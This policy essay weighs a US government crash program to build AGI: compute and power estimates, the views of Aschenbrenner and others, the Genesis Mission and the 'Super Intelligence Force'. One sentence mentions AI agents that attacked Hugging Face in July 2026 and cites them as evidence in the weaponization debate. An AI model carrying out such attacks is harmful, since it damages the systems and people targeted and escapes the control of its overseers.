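The 7.4 gigawatt estimate is probably too low. Berg and Ho assume 40 percent utilization, and they seem to have reduced the power in the same proportion. But a chip doing 40 percent of its peak arithmetic uses much more than 40 percent of its peak power, because it spends the rest of the time moving data. Without that reduction, the estimate is 18.5 gigawatts. Nvidia's 2025 server racks draw roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which gives about 19 gigawatts. Chips bought in 2027 should need less power, but a project this size would still probably need well over 7.4 gigawatts.

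Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. The government might start such a project only if there were a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. A sudden rise in demand would push up prices. Their calculation also leaves out the time for trial runs, which could be considerable when each run is far larger than any before it.

### How the estimate looks in late 2026

The companies have since exceeded the spending that Berg and Ho assumed, which averaged $230 billion a year. Nvidia alone reported $89 billion of data center revenue for the quarter to July 2026, or $356 billion a year at that rate. If three-quarters of it came from chips in the United States, roughly the American share of AI compute that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the US total is $267 billion a year. The country's total compute therefore seems to be growing at least as fast as Berg and Ho projected.

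The largest AI data center in operation is far smaller than Berg and Ho's project would need. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest, at about 946 megawatts. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 would hold about 1.35 million H100-equivalents and could do roughly 10^28 operations in 100 days, a twentieth of Berg and Ho's run.

Finishing a 100-day training run by the end of 2027 no longer looks feasible. The run would have to start by late September, and as of December 2026 the government had not begun to pool anyone's chips. Even a project approved in January 2027 would have about eight months to take control of the chips, connect them and finish its trial runs.

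The project would also have to use nearly all the country's AI chips for those 100 days. The companies now use many of them to serve customers, whose payments help fund more chips. A government might reasonably take fewer, but its run would then be smaller and its lead over private developers shorter.

### The case for a national project

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended, above all, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a DX rating so that suppliers would put the project's orders first. Private companies would still do the research, so the proposal was closer to Warp Speed than to Los Alamos. Congress has not funded the program.

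In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become so important to military power that the government would take control of the leading research by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people wanted it to. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, where the government would guard their methods as closely as it guards bomber designs. His main concern was that Chinese spies could easily steal secrets from AI companies.

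Aschenbrenner had a point about security, but spies stole secrets from Los Alamos even though it was a secure site. Moving AI researchers to a secure site would make theft slower and riskier without ruling it out.

The economist Sebastien Laye argues in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the government should coordinate the companies instead of running the research. The government would define the goal, set tests, fund some riskier projects, help with compute and protect the companies from spies. Laye's goal is an AI system that can do ten years of AI research in one year, and he was certain such a program could achieve it within a year.

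Laye cites a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six forecasters and five policy experts. Many of them doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the best researchers work for a few private companies, but they saw a need for government help with security.

Nobody has tried Laye's plan, and he seems far too confident in his one-year forecast. Warp Speed began with a known target and a clear test, and anyone carrying out Laye's plan would still have to find both. AI companies are already building without knowing whether they will recover the money, so guaranteed purchases would matter most if investors stopped funding them.

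### The case against

Some critics object mainly to the comparison with the bomb. In a column written in September 2026 or later, Tooze points out that the people in charge this time are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. When they warn of disaster and ask for regulation, others suspect them of protecting their market position. He adds that the Manhattan Project began an era of publicly funded university science that the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose. An administration that has cut research budgets may be poorly placed to run a similar project.

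In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one parallel: the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a few chief executives alone decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI may come later, when someone misuses a model that anyone can get. She thinks the government needs more time to prepare for these threats, but a project meant to reach AGI sooner would leave it less time.

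Li (2025) works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li argues that the atomic bomb was a single technical breakthrough, while AI improves because many people in many places constantly change its data, methods and hardware. Chinese developers made progress despite American chip controls, so control over compute would not give one government control over AI. Li also doubts that the United States could keep up steady funding, supply enough power, or persuade agencies, universities and companies to share their data.

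Li has an obvious interest in discouraging an American project, but the evidence on ideas supports part of the argument. Open models, many of them Chinese, have stayed only a few months behind the best models. Still, new ideas have not made compute less valuable, because companies that adopt a better training method usually use it in larger runs.

Critics of Aschenbrenner also dispute that a government takeover is inevitable. Electricity, steel and jet engines are essential to war, but the American government buys them from private companies. It keeps the last few steps secret, such as how to assemble a stealth bomber, and leaves most of the supply chain alone. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their production. If AI is a general input like electricity, governments can buy models from companies and protect only their own data and uses.

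The disagreement depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. An army can't fight with electricity alone, but a model that can break into computer systems with little help is closer to a finished weapon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are some evidence for Aschenbrenner's side. Even if a model is close to a finished weapon, the government could restrict who gets it without taking over the company that made it.

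### How a takeover could slow AI down

Merging the companies would slow work at first. When the Army took over construction for the bomb project in June 1942, the project's first commander put off buying the Oak Ridge site until the science was more certain. His replacement, Groves, approved the purchase that September. A government takeover of the AI companies would probably cause more delay, because the companies and their shareholders could challenge it in court and staff could quit.

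Security rules could also exclude people the project needs. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. American security clearances normally require citizenship. The bomb project accepted refugees and foreign scientists because it needed them, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union.

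A merged project would also have to keep improving its methods. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Suppose a national project has 4.5 times the compute of the largest company, but secrecy and lost staff reduce its yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2. The companies would then gain on it by a factor of 1.5 each year, and its advantage would be gone after 3.7 years (1.5^3.7 ≈ 4.5). If the project had absorbed all the leading companies, no one would be left to overtake it, but AI as a whole would progress more slowly than before.

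Merging would also bring gains, because a single project would not waste compute on several companies' versions of the same experiment and could tell all its researchers which approaches had failed. No one has good evidence on whether these gains would exceed the losses. Merging brings compute forward by only about a year, so a chaotic twelve-month transition could cancel the whole benefit.

### The Genesis Mission

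President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a way to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order put the Energy Department in charge, whose national laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The department is to link its supercomputers and scientific data in a closed loop where AI proposes an experiment, an automated laboratory runs it and the results inform the next proposal. The government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* counts 15 federal agencies in the Mission.

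Officials have encouraged the comparison with the atomic bomb project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons. The trade news site ExecutiveGov quotes him invoking both the Manhattan Project and Apollo when the Mission began.

An August 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu gives the fullest account of the funding. On July 22 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The White House put federal commitments to the Mission at over $5 billion, and partners have promised the department more than $800 million. Microsoft's share includes $40 million of cloud computing credits, and IBM offered $50 million of access to its quantum computers.

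Most of the projects have nine months to show results. The director of Oak Ridge expects only about a tenth to receive money for the next phase. This resembles the parallel prototypes in Nelson's fighter aircraft example. Some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research and that the deadline will favor teams that can produce something to show quickly.

One project, Prometheus, has already reached the second phase. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, and it received $60 million over three years to use AI in designing, building and running a nuclear reactor. It aims to do this at least twice as fast as usual and to cut operating costs by more than half.

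The Mission has some features of a crash program, including several routes and cooperation between government laboratories and companies. But its $5 billion is less than 1 percent of what the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026, and about 0.02 percent of GDP. Its target is also broad, since the department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. The projects range from fusion and battery materials to particle physics. They mostly apply AI to other sciences, and together they do not amount to an attempt to build AGI.

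The Mission could still speed up AI indirectly. Better materials or cheaper reactors might eventually ease the shortage of chips and power, but a reactor takes years to build, so this is unlikely to matter before the 2030s.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it, and its members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor.

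The Force first met on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and ordered a study of AI risks. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the Force has no enforcement power of its own. Under its charter, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

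The Justice Department created its own body to work with the Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body coordinates cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, and absorbed a task force the department had announced in January.

The Force's work so far has been closer to oversight than to development. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. It will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Accounts of its launch mention no separate budget, and none of its announced tasks involves buying chips or training a model. CNA reported that officials at the Force's December 3 meeting with the Accord's signers repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries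 about cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat.

Democrats have criticized the Force for having too little power. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. A crash program to build AGI would need that authority even more, because only Congress can fund it. As of December 2026, Congress had not funded such a program, and the government had neither merged the companies' compute nor announced a DX rating for AI.
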